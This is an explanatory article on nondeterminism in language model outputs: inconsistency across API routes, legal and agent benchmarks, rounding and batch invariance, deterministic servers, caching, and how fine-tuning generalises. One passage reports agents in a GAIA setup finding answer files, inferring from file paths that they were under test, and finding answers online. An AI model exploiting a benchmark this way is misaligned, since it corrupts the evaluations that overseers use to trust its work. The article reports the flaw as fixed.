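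Counting the prompts whose label changed in any run also gives a higher figure than comparing pairs of runs. GPT-6 Luna, used through Microsoft's Azure, changed its label on 18 of 70 prompts (26%), but two runs of the same prompt had a 13.7% chance of giving different labels. The second figure is the better guide to how often two customers with the same case would get different answers.

The route affected consistency for at least one model. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its full output on 31 prompts through Anthropic's API but only two through Amazon Bedrock, with the same model version and settings. The gap in cited passages, 11 against one, was also too large to attribute to chance, although the gap in labels was not. Suzuki reports no detectable route difference for the other six models. That holds for the first day, but over both days Gemini 3.8 Flash changed its output on 41 prompts through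 Google's cloud platform and 22 through its Gemini API. The shop should therefore test the route it will use.

Gemini 3.8 Flash also shows why one day of testing isn't enough. On each day it gave the same label in all five runs of every prompt, but between the two days the label changed on one prompt through one route and on two through the other. When Suzuki tried a set of 49 much shorter prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 through Bedrock returned identical output across runs of each prompt on the first day, but on the second day, two runs of the same prompt differed 24% of the time.

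When Suzuki turned reasoning down to its lowest setting on the eight deployments that allowed it, the number of prompts with label changes rose on seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's API, it rose from 14 to 42. Hidden reasoning therefore doesn't seem to explain the label changes, even though reasoning tokens can vary from run to run.

In another experiment, Suzuki controlled the server, which ran Gemma 4 31B, a model whose weights anyone can download. Servers usually process several requests together in a batch. Batch invariance means that the other requests in a batch don't affect a request's computed result. Suzuki sent the 70 prompts from eight senders at once, five times each, first with batch invariance on and then with it off. With it on, all 350 outputs matched those from an earlier test that sent one request at a time. With it off, the full output varied on 58 prompts and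 the label on five. The run took 18% longer with it on. The server, model and prompts stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the way a service runs a model can cause variation by itself, for reasons the next section explains.

Suzuki's employer sells a document assessment system built to give identical output every time, and Suzuki is the inventor on a provisional patent application for it. Nobody outside the company has yet reproduced the results. This conflict of interest matters more for the paper's claims about its own system than for the commercial comparison, which anyone with the prompts can repeat. (The first day's 350 calls cost between about $1 and $110 per deployment.)

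More importantly, Suzuki did not measure accuracy, so Gemini 3.8 Flash may have been consistently right or consistently wrong. Five runs per day is also a small sample. A model that departed from its usual label 45% of the time would still give that label in all five runs about one time in twenty.

### Hard legal questions

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tests whether models pick the same winner when given the same legal case repeatedly. To show why changing answers matter in law, it cites a judge whom the Supreme Court of Virginia removed from the bench for settling a child custody case with a coin toss. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme took 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which one judge dissented. They had OpenAI's o1 model condense each case into five paragraphs, change the names, and give both sides' best arguments with equal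 strength. For each case, they then asked three models 20 times each, at temperature zero, which side should win.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its answer at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. The researchers also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, although its temperature is fixed at 1. It changed its answer on 14 of them. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

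Two other findings are more likely to last. First, the steadiest model was not the most accurate. Claude was unstable on a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o, but it agreed with the real court 52.9% of the time and GPT-4o 53.9%. Gemini agreed 46.4% of the time. Second, the models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500 questions, though that is about twice as many as chance alone would produce. The shop therefore can't assume that a list of troublesome requests compiled with one model will work for another.

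A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently on each run. One would hope for this kind of disagreement between two thoughtful judges, but it is a problem when both answers come from the same model.

These questions were hard by design, since real judges had split over them. The results show what can happen in grey areas, such as boots that a customer has worn once indoors, but they are weak evidence about routine requests. Running each question 20 times also helped to reveal the problem, because GPT-4o and Gemini gave the same answer in nearly every run on many of the unstable questions. If only one run in 20 disagrees, someone who looks at five of those runs will miss it three times out of four.

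### Agents, and whether a better model is enough

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark in which agents browse the web, handle files and work through several steps to an answer. They also used 26 τ-bench tasks in which agents change bookings and issue refunds for airline customers. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it.

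Agents that solved a task on one attempt often failed it on another. On the tracker, outcome consistency across the two benchmarks ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Corrected for the small number of runs, these scores mean that two attempts at the same task had different outcomes about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and about 8% for the most consistent.

The researchers also combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score, which rose only slightly over the two years while accuracy climbed. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The results do not cover the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 models that Suzuki tested.

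Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. Some of the pattern in outcome consistency may also arise because weak models fail hard tasks every time, which counts as consistent. The least accurate agent on the tracker solved 16.7% of tasks and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while one that solved 50.3% scored 0.55.

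Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from capability. They concede that a perfectly accurate agent would also be reliable, but call this point vacuous in practice. Current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks, so the gap is likely to persist.

Both sides are partly right, because accuracy limits how low outcome consistency can be, but the limit is tight only when accuracy is high. For an average accuracy a, outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)², which is its value when every task has the same chance of success. This minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Three agents on the tracker have an accuracy of about 80%, so their outcome consistency could have been anywhere from roughly 0.36 to 1. It was between 0.81 and 0.87.

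The objection gets stronger as models improve, and for simple refund requests it may already be mostly right. But it only concerns whether the answer is correct. Through Anthropic's API, Claude Opus 5.5 kept the same label on 59 prompts but cited different passages on 13 of them, an inconsistency that more accurate labels would not fix.

Faults in a benchmark can also distort consistency scores. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Every agent was more accurate on these 26 tasks than on the original 50, but consistency did not reliably improve.

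The Princeton University team also reports several problems with its GAIA setup, all since fixed. Agents could open a file that contained the correct answer, tell from file paths that they were taking a known benchmark, or find copies of the answers online. This can make an agent look erratic if it finds the answers only on some runs, or both accurate and consistent if it finds them every time. Missing software also made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet, and the outcome consistency formula would have given each of those tasks a perfect score because the result was always the same.

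### Why some studies find little variation

Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict all of this in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*. They gave three models 993 practice questions for an exam on Scrum, a method of organising software projects, and ran the whole set five times with each of three prompt styles. Accuracy differed by at most 1.6 percentage points between the best and worst runs, and in one case by only 0.2. The researchers conclude that the models were stable.

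But they compared total scores, in which changes on individual questions can cancel out. Suppose a model answers 100 of the 993 questions by coin toss and the rest the same way every time. On each run it gets about 50 of the 100 right, give or take five, so its total accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.5 percentage points. Vilar and colleagues report standard deviations between 0.10 and 0.58 points. The higher figure, from GPT-5 mini, could come from a model that answers more than a hundred of the questions by coin toss.

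The lower figure, from Gemini 3 Flash, indicates stability. If all the variation came from coin-toss questions, there would be only about four of them. It could also come from more questions on which the model's answer rarely changes. The researchers would have to report agreement for each question to show which is the case.

Singh and Vempati ran Llama 3.3 70B five times on 28 tasks from their benchmark. Its mean score stayed between 0.770 and 0.796, but the number of tasks it passed ranged from 13 to 16. The mean score includes partial credit, so it barely moves when a small slip turns a pass into a failure. The number of passes is more useful to a physicist whose simulation needs a valid command, but its range doesn't show how many individual tasks had different results between runs.

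How often a model repeats its answer also depends on the kind of question. The Scrum questions come with a fixed list of options, and most have an answer in a short official guide. Suzuki chose cases where the model had to find and quote evidence in long documents, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose cases that had divided judges. A model that gives one option much more probability than the others will tend to pick it every time, but when two options are nearly tied, a small disturbance can change the answer.

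A refund desk gets both routine and borderline requests. Suppose 95% are routine and always get the same decision, while the model decides the borderline 5% by coin toss. Pairwise agreement over all requests is then 97.5%, even though two customers with the same borderline case would get different decisions half the time. The shop should therefore include enough borderline cases in its test to score them separately.

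## Why identical requests get different outputs, and how to make them match

When a shop sends the same refund request to a language model twice and gets two different replies, the service may have deliberately added randomness, or the server may have rounded its calculations differently each time. The shop can turn off the randomness if the service offers a setting for it. The rounding is harder to control because it depends on the server's software and on the other requests the server is handling.

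### Deliberate sampling

At temperature 1, the refund reply in the first section had a 0.731 chance of beginning with "Yes". The software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and picks "Yes" if the number is below 0.731.

Computers usually generate such numbers with a formula, and the seed is the formula's starting value. The same seed produces the same series of numbers, so if the first number is 0.70, the reply begins with "Yes" on every run. A shop that wants five different drafts of an email can use five seeds and reproduce any draft later by reusing its seed.

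A seed may not reproduce an output on a server that handles many requests at once. If all the requests draw random numbers from one shared series, a new request can take the number that another request would have received. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that prevents this by giving each request its own series. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that SGLang, an open-source program for running models on a server, computes the random numbers from the request's seed.

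A seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. If rounding moves the probability of "Yes" from 0.731 to 0.729 between two runs, a draw of 0.730 gives "Yes" on one run and "No" on the other. Tiny changes in the scores can also alter the output of greedy decoding by reversing the order of two nearly tied tokens.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers with a limited number of significant digits, and round off the rest. This means that the order of an addition can change its result. In the example that Thinking Machines gives, 1e20 stands for 1 followed by twenty zeros:

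(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that the 0.1 falls beyond the last digit it can store, and rounding removes it. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, so the 0.1 remains.

The same problem occurs with less extreme numbers. Thinking Machines took eight numbers whose true total is zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

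A language model performs an enormous number of such additions for each token, often in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits (between two and three decimal digits). *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which a rounding difference changed a reply. At the 280th token, one candidate's score was 24.625 on one run and 24.5 on another. The difference of 0.125 is the smallest step BF16 allows for numbers of this size, but it reversed the order of the two leading tokens, and the rest of the reply changed.

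Small differences in scores matter most when the model gives no token a probability near 1. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured token probabilities for four models while varying the other requests on the same processor. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 barely moved. The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains much of this. If only "Yes" and "No" are possible, raising the score of "Yes" by 0.125 moves its probability from 0.500 to 0.531, but only from 0.990 to 0.991. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that the token probabilities from one run may be enough to estimate how much a reply is likely to vary. A shop could use this estimate to find requests with unstable replies without running every request repeatedly.

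### How other people's requests change the order

Most models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have many cores working at once. According to a common explanation, the cores finish in an unpredictable order, and the GPU adds their results together as they arrive, so the rounding changes from run to run.

Thinking Machines argues that this explanation is mostly wrong for language models answering requests. GPUs can add results in the order they arrive, but programmers have found ways to avoid this with little loss of speed, and the calculations that produce a token usually don't add results this way. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time, even though many cores were working in parallel.

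The order of addition changes because the server processes requests in batches, and the best way to divide the work depends on the batch's size. Suppose the server has two cores and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4 for the shop's request, keeping three significant digits. If the shop's request is alone, the server splits the sum so that both cores have work. One core adds 1000 and 4 to get 1004, which rounds to 1000, while the other adds 4 and 4 to get 8. The total is 1008, which rounds to 1010. If there are four requests, each core can take two whole sums. One core adds the shop's numbers from left to right, and each 4 is lost in rounding, so the total is 1000.

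The server would give the same results if it received the same requests in the same batches. But the shop controls only its own request and can't know who else is using the service at that moment. Thinking Machines points out that servers without GPUs have this problem too.

Besides batch size, the way a server processes a prompt can vary. It may read a long prompt all at once or in several pieces, and it may reuse calculations stored from an earlier request that began with the same text. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *DETENT* that a server can group its additions differently when it reads 150 tokens at once than when it reads 100 and generates the other 50.

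Thinking Machines' account has at least one exception. On Nvidia's H100 GPU, Qi and colleagues got different replies to one prompt even when they sent it alone, with greedy decoding. The variation stopped when they disabled the default software for attention, the part of the model that combines information from earlier tokens. They did not establish what that software was doing. So people who run their own server can't assume that sending one request at a time will make the replies match.

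### One changed token and the text after it

In September 2025, Thinking Machines reported sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. With greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per reply, the model produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two replies picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching.

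All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city. The 992 replies split later. When Thinking Machines switched to batch-invariant calculations, all 1,000 replies were identical.

A difference in one token spreads to later ones because the model generates each token based on those before it. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two replies to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

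Most of these changes don't affect the conclusion. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, using greedy decoding. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the load changed the text of 790 replies but the final answer on only 33 problems. For Llama-3.1-70B, it changed the text of 484 replies and the final answer on 16 problems. Accuracy hardly changed, and for the Qwen model it stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. At a refund desk, a busy server would often change the wording of a reply and occasionally change the decision.

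The effect can be much larger for models that write long reasoning before they answer. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, varied the batch size, the type of GPU and the number of GPUs. Under greedy decoding, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, varied by up to 9%, and the length of its replies by up to 9,000 tokens. These are worst-case figures from one older model, and they include hardware changes that a customer may rarely encounter. But such variation is a serious problem for anyone comparing two models, since a gap of a few points could come from the machines they ran on.

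One remedy is to keep more digits. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the 32-bit format FP32 made replies almost perfectly repeatable. But it needs twice as much memory for the weights as a 16-bit format, about 28 gigabytes instead of 14 for a model with 7 billion weights. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. Extra digits make rounding errors smaller and so less likely to reverse the ranking of two tokens, but they don't rule it out. To rule it out, the server has to add the numbers in the same order every time.

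### Batch-invariant calculation

Normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention are the three operations in a typical language model that add up long lists of numbers. A server becomes batch-invariant if, in all three, it adds the numbers in an order that doesn't depend on the other requests.

Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent a token to keep them within a manageable range, which involves adding up their squares. The server can give each token to one core, which does the whole sum, and process any extra tokens as cores become free. The order of addition changes only when there are fewer tokens than cores and the software splits a sum to use the spare cores. The simplest fix is to leave those cores idle.

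In matrix multiplication, the server computes each entry of the result by multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the products. It normally divides the result into rectangular tiles and gives each tile to one core. For small batches, it may split the sums between cores or switch to a different hardware instruction, and either can change the order in which the products are added. The fix is to use the same tile size and instruction for every batch. Thinking Machines' batch-invariant program, which does this, was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard software. When Gond and colleagues tested it with matrices from Llama-3.1-8B, its top speed was 63% lower, so the slowdown depends heavily on the model and the hardware.

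Attention is the hardest operation to make consistent because it also adds across all the earlier tokens, and servers store results for those tokens to avoid recomputing them. Suppose a server works in blocks of 32 tokens, with 80 tokens stored and 48 new ones. If it handles the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the stored tokens and two for the new ones. If it handles all 128 together, it needs only four blocks and adds them in a different order. Thinking Machines avoids this difference by putting the new tokens into the store first, then treating the whole text the same way.

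Long texts create another difficulty because the server has to split the sum between cores to finish quickly. It normally chooses the number of pieces based on how many cores are free, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. Thinking Machines fixes the size of the pieces instead, so the 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whatever else the server is doing.

Batch-invariant software is slower. In a separate test by Thinking Machines with the smaller Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. In Suzuki's test with a different model, described in the previous section, the slowdown was only 18%.

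The slowdown also affects people who never asked for matching replies. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 931 tokens per second for 11 requests. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable reply, the whole batch had to use the slower calculations, and speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

### Other ways to keep the order fixed

Researchers have since tried to get the same repeatability with less overhead. Several of their systems use the fact that most standard GPU programs add numbers in the same order whenever the batch has the same *shape*, meaning the same number of requests or tokens.

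Gond and colleagues' LLM-42 generates tokens in the ordinary, fast way, then checks them by running a fixed number of recent tokens through the model again in a batch whose shape never changes. If the check produces the same tokens, the server releases them to the user. If not, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the next token from the check, discards the rest and continues from there. It also replaces the stored calculations with those from the check, so hidden rounding differences can't affect later tokens.

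Only requests with repeatability turned on go through the check. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, which is close to full speed. Checking more tokens at a time means that each mismatch wastes more work. The server had to redo about 7% of tokens when it checked 32 at a time, but 46% when it checked 256. Checking very few tokens at a time uses the GPU inefficiently, so LLM-42 checks short stretches from several requests together.

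Zhao and colleagues' CoRun prevents the differences instead of correcting them. It processes each prompt separately, then generates replies in batches of a fixed size (256 in their tests), filling any empty places with dummy tokens. It produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than batch-invariant software did. But prompts have to queue, and the dummy tokens waste computation when there are few users. With one active request and more than 64 places to fill, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant software. It is better suited to running thousands of test questions overnight than to a customer service desk that receives few requests at a time.

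To test repeatability, Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts on each of three models, alone and in a batch, and generated up to eight tokens per reply. The test required both the text and the probability of each chosen token to match exactly. Comparing probabilities can reveal rounding differences long before they change the text. Eight tokens would be far too few for comparing text alone, since the replies about Feynman did not differ until token 103.

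BlockLock, from Qi and colleagues, processes prompts in batches with a fixed number of requests and a fixed amount of space for each. When the other requests in the batch changed, all pairs of replies to the same request matched with BlockLock, compared with 52.59% with ordinary batching. BlockLock added 5% to 7% to the running time on vLLM, a widely used server program. The increase is larger when prompts vary in length, because short ones leave much of their space empty, and it reached 44% for one group of code-editing requests. The replies match only as long as the batch size stays the same, so a server with uneven traffic would have to wait for requests or add dummy ones.

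Many fast GPU programs are batch-invariant once their settings are fixed, but servers choose those settings based on the batch. Xin and colleagues' Detent analyses the code that makes this choice, finds the few values that depend on the batch, and replaces them with constants (six for Llama-3.1-70B). Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into vLLM and SGLang.

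However, the best constants depend on the traffic. With constants tuned for short chats, one model took more than four times as long on lengthy documents as it did with the best constants for those documents. An operator who changes the constants to suit new traffic may also change the replies.

The developers of each system ran these comparisons themselves, and the results depend heavily on the tests they chose. Qi and colleagues found that a system modelled on CoRun took more than three times as long as BlockLock, but they gave that system only four requests to fill its 256 places. Xin and colleagues report that LLM-42 took about four to five times as long as Detent when every request needed a repeatable reply. When at most 20% did, LLM-42 was slightly faster at processing a large collection of documents. The baseline, SGLang's own repeatable mode, also ran 1.76 times as fast in the version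 that Xin and colleagues used as in the older one behind LLM-42, so anyone choosing between these systems should measure them again on current software.

### What a repeatable server has to guarantee

Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define repeatability for the whole server. Their definition first fixes a configuration, which covers the weights, the number format, the hardware and the software. Take any two runs of the server, T₁ and T₂, under that configuration, and one request from each, r₁ and r₂. Let view(r, T) be the list of everything the server outputs for request r during run T: at each position, all the scores and the chosen token. The server is deterministic if, whenever

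prompt(r₁) = prompt(r₂) and sampler(r₁) = sampler(r₂),

one of view(r₁, T₁) and view(r₂, T₂) is identical to the beginning of the other. The sampler is the state of the random number series when the request arrives. The two lists may have different lengths because one run may stop earlier, but they have to agree exactly as far as both go.

This test is stricter than comparing texts because the scores have to match to the last digit. It also covers every variation in how the server does its work, not just batch size. Qin and colleagues tested vLLM's batch-invariant mode and SGLang's deterministic mode, each with two attention programs, FlashAttention-3 (FA3) and Triton. Three of the four combinations matched in every comparison with Llama3.1-8B, but none did with Gemma3-4B. The table shows how many pairs of scores matched for Gemma3-4B.

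| Server mode and attention program | Different batch | Prompt read in pieces | Same text generated or read as a prompt | Stored calculations reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |

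One cause was that the version of the calculation FA3 used depended on the length of the longest text in the batch. A long request from another user could therefore change the scores for a short one.

These mismatches don't show how often a customer would see different text, since most small changes in scores leave the leading token in place. Qin and colleagues say a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, because the developers may never have intended the mode to cover that variation. Still, the results are a good reason to test a server's repeatable mode with the exact model it will run. Xin and colleagues found both modes batch-invariant with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B under greedy decoding. But SGLang's seeded replies changed in all 20 tests where another request in the batch used greedy decoding or a different sampling method.

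Qin and colleagues' server, Vosti, produced matching outputs in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. A computer-checked proof supports the result, although it assumes that the GPU and the software that translates programs for it work as expected. Vosti generates tokens faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode and the ordinary modes of both vLLM and SGLang.

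As Qin and colleagues point out, a server that always returned the same meaningless token would satisfy their definition perfectly.

### What customers of a hosted service can set

Users who run a downloadable model on their own server can turn on a batch-invariant mode, but with a hosted service they can change only the settings the provider offers.

OpenAI tells developers who want "mostly deterministic" replies to send the same seed with every request, keep all other settings the same, and check the system_fingerprint field in each reply. This field identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and settings that produced the reply, and it changes when OpenAI updates them. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that replies may still vary when both the seed and the fingerprint match. That would be expected if the server isn't batch-invariant, because other customers'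 requests can change the batch without changing the configuration. Microsoft also says that replies usually vary more when the request sets a higher limit on their length (*Más información sobre cómo usar la salida reproducible (versión preliminar)*, the Spanish edition of its guide).

A model may not accept every setting in a general guide. OpenAI still lists reproducible outputs in its advanced guide, but most of the commercial deployments Suzuki tested rejected or ignored a temperature of zero. A service may also ignore a seed, so the shop should repeat a request with a fixed seed to see whether the seed has any effect.

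Outputs can also change because some model names don't refer to a fixed version. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry for 24 November 2026 states that the model behind "chat-latest" changes regularly, and recommends the GPT-6.2 family for business use instead. A shop that wants stable answers should request a dated version if the provider has one, and save the fingerprint with each reply.

With these settings, the shop can remove deliberate randomness and detect some changes at the provider. It can't control the order in which the provider's server adds numbers. If it needs identical text every time, it can run its own server or reuse saved replies instead of generating a new one for each request.

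### Stored answers

The surest way to give the same reply twice is to save the first one and send it again. The software computes a short code, or key, from the request and looks it up in a table. If the key is there, it returns the saved text without running the model. (Providers also advertise "prompt caching", which is different. It saves the calculations for the beginning of a prompt, but the model still writes a new reply.)

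With exact matching, the software reuses a stored reply only if every character of the key, the text it compares between requests, is the same. The replies then match perfectly, but the key has to cover more than the question. Suppose two customers both type "Can I still return my boots?", one on day 12 and the other on day 45. If the key covers only the question, the second customer gets the first one's approval. The key has to include everything that could affect the answer, such as the order record, the returns policy and the model version. But the more it includes, the less often two requests match, and if it includes the time of day, almost none will.

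Storage also makes mistakes permanent. If a model wrongly refuses a particular request on 5% of runs, then without storage about one customer in twenty gets the wrong answer. With storage, there is a 95% chance that everyone gets the right answer and a 5% chance that everyone gets the wrong one. The average error rate is the same, so storage improves consistency but not accuracy. An employee can improve accuracy by checking each answer before it is stored, which is practical for a few hundred common questions. When the returns period changes from 30 days to 14, the shop has to delete every answer that relied on the old policy.

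Customers rarely type exactly the same words, so some systems match questions by meaning. They turn each question into a sentence embedding, the list of numbers introduced in the first section, and compare it with the embeddings of saved questions. A common measure of similarity is

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists treated as arrows in space. The result is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, say 0.95, the software returns the saved answer.

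This can send one customer the answer to another customer's question. "Can I return boots after 29 days?" and "Can I return boots after 31 days?" have almost the same words, so their embeddings are likely to be very close, but under a 30-day policy they need opposite answers. The same could happen with two questions that differ only in saying "with a receipt" or "without a receipt". Raising the threshold prevents some false matches but also makes the software miss more rewordings with the same meaning.

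Even a low rate of false matches can affect many customers. If the shop gets 10,000 questions a month, answers 60% of them from storage, and 2% of those matches are false, 120 customers a month get an answer to a question they didn't ask. Their questions never reach the model, so it can't correct the mismatch. Matching by meaning is reasonable for opening hours, where a false match does little harm. For refund decisions, the software should at least check that dates, amounts and conditions are identical before it reuses an answer.

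### Requests that differ by a comma

Batch-invariant servers, their lower-overhead alternatives and exact-match storage all keep the output the same only while the input and configuration are unchanged. Qin and colleagues' definition applies only when the two prompts are identical, so if a customer adds a comma, the server can give any reply and still satisfy the definition.

Unlike rounding, an added comma changes the tokens that the model reads. The model therefore starts from different numbers, and these can differ in more than the last digits. Suppose one customer writes "I bought these boots 12 days ago and I haven't worn them" and another writes the same sentence with a comma after "ago". Even on a perfectly repeatable server, the model could approve the first request every time and refuse the second every time.

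## What training on examples does and does not settle about new inputs

Few customers word a refund request exactly as someone else has before. A repeatable server always gives the same request the same answer, but whether that answer is right depends on weights learned from other texts. Generalisation means that behaviour learned from training examples carries over to new inputs. It often works, and a mathematical proof can sometimes put a limit on the average error, but that limit doesn't guarantee the right answer to any particular new request.

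### Why developers train on examples instead of writing rules

In ordinary software, a programmer can write a shop's returns policy as one line that refunds an item if it is unworn and the customer bought it at most 30 days ago. The line works on day 30 and day 31 even if nobody tested them, because the computer applies the same comparison to every number.

A language model has no such line. Each of its billions of weights helps produce answers to many questions, and nobody knows how to set them by hand so that every customer who asks on day 31 gets a refusal. Developers instead collect examples, such as a request from day 12 with an approval and one from day 45 with a refusal. The training program adjusts the weights until the model gives those answers, and the developers hope it will also get day 30 and day 31 right.

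The shop can put its policy in the system prompt, which usually helps. But the model also learned from examples how to follow instructions, so it still has to generalise when it applies the policy to a new request. If the shop wants certainty in comparing the request with the policy, it has to do that step in ordinary code and use the model only to read the date and the condition of the boots from the customer's message.

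### How one example changes the answer to another

At each training step, the program takes an example and computes a gradient, a list with one number per weight. Each number is how much the model's error on that example would change if the weight rose slightly. The program then adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. Because the model uses the same weights for every request, the step also changes its answers to other requests.

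Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study this side effect in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Let η be the size of the step, L(u) the model's error on the training example u, and z(o) its score for some answer to a different request o. The step changes the weights by −η∇L(u), where ∇ stands for the gradient, so for a small step the score changes by roughly

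Δz(o) ≈ −η ∇z(o) · ∇L(u)

The dot denotes an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. It can be large if the answers to both requests depend on the same weights, and learning one answer then changes the other. If it is close to zero, the other answer barely changes.

A toy model with two weights shows how this works. One weight applies if the item is unworn, and the other applies if it is footwear. The score for approval is the sum of the weights that apply, and the probability of approval is 1 / (1 + exp(−score)). Both weights start at zero, so every request starts with a 50% chance of approval. Training then takes one step towards approving unworn boots, then one towards refusing worn boots, with η = 1.

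| Request | Chance of approval at the start | After learning to approve unworn boots | After then learning to refuse worn boots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unworn boots | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Worn boots | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Unworn coat | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Worn coat | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first step raises both weights to 0.5. That makes the model more likely to approve an unworn coat, which is correct, but also more likely to approve worn boots, which is wrong. The second step lowers the footwear weight, which partly corrects the error on worn boots but also makes the model less likely to approve unworn boots, which it had been getting right.

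If training keeps alternating between the two examples, the model eventually gets both kinds of boots right nearly every time, and unworn coats as well. But neither weight applies to worn coats, so their chance of approval stays at 0.50 however long training on boots continues.

In a real model, almost every request involves almost every weight, and the gradients change as the weights change. This makes it impractical to work out in advance how training on thousands of examples will affect each possible request. The formula is also an approximation, and it becomes less accurate as the training steps get larger.

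### What counts as similar

Ren's doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), extends this work by splitting the effect of a training step on the model's prediction for another input into three factors. The first is the gap between the model's current prediction and the training answer, so an example the model already gets right has little effect. The second accounts for the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. The third is the inner product of the gradients for the two inputs, which Ren describes as a measure of similarity specific to the model.

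This similarity often matches what people see. Ren trained a model to recognise handwritten digits and gave it one extra training step on a picture of a 4. The step also made the model more likely to label a 9 as a 4, but it hardly changed how the model labelled a 0, which looks less like a 4 than a 9 does.

But the two kinds of similarity don't have to match. Two texts generated by the same model can have very similar gradients even when their meanings are unrelated. To a customer, "I never wore these boots" and "They went straight from the box into the cupboard" mean much the same for a refund, but the sentences share few words. "I never wore these boots outdoors" looks much like the first sentence but may call for a different decision. The shop can't assume that the model groups these requests as its staff would. The next section covers tests with reworded requests, which can show how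 often the answers differ.

Ren also fine-tuned language models on 5,000 examples and tracked how likely they were to give other responses. Rephrased versions of a training answer became more likely at first, but less likely as training went on. Ren attributes this to two opposing effects. Learning an answer makes similar answers more likely, but it also takes probability from all other answers, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The first effect fades once the model has learned the answer.

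More surprisingly, the model became steadily more likely to answer one training question with the correct answer to another. A model that the shop fine-tuned on a 30-day limit for boots and a 14-day limit for sale items might start giving some boot customers the 14-day limit. Ren suggests this could explain one type of hallucination, but calls the explanation hypothetical. The largest model in these experiments had only 2.8 billion weights, so the effect may be weaker or stronger in today's commercial models.

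The same mechanism may help explain over-refusal, in which a model trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuses harmless ones that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to this problem, but only to the first token of each reply, because the mathematics is more complicated for whole replies. The first token is a reasonable choice because it can determine the rest of the reply.

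### From single examples to averages

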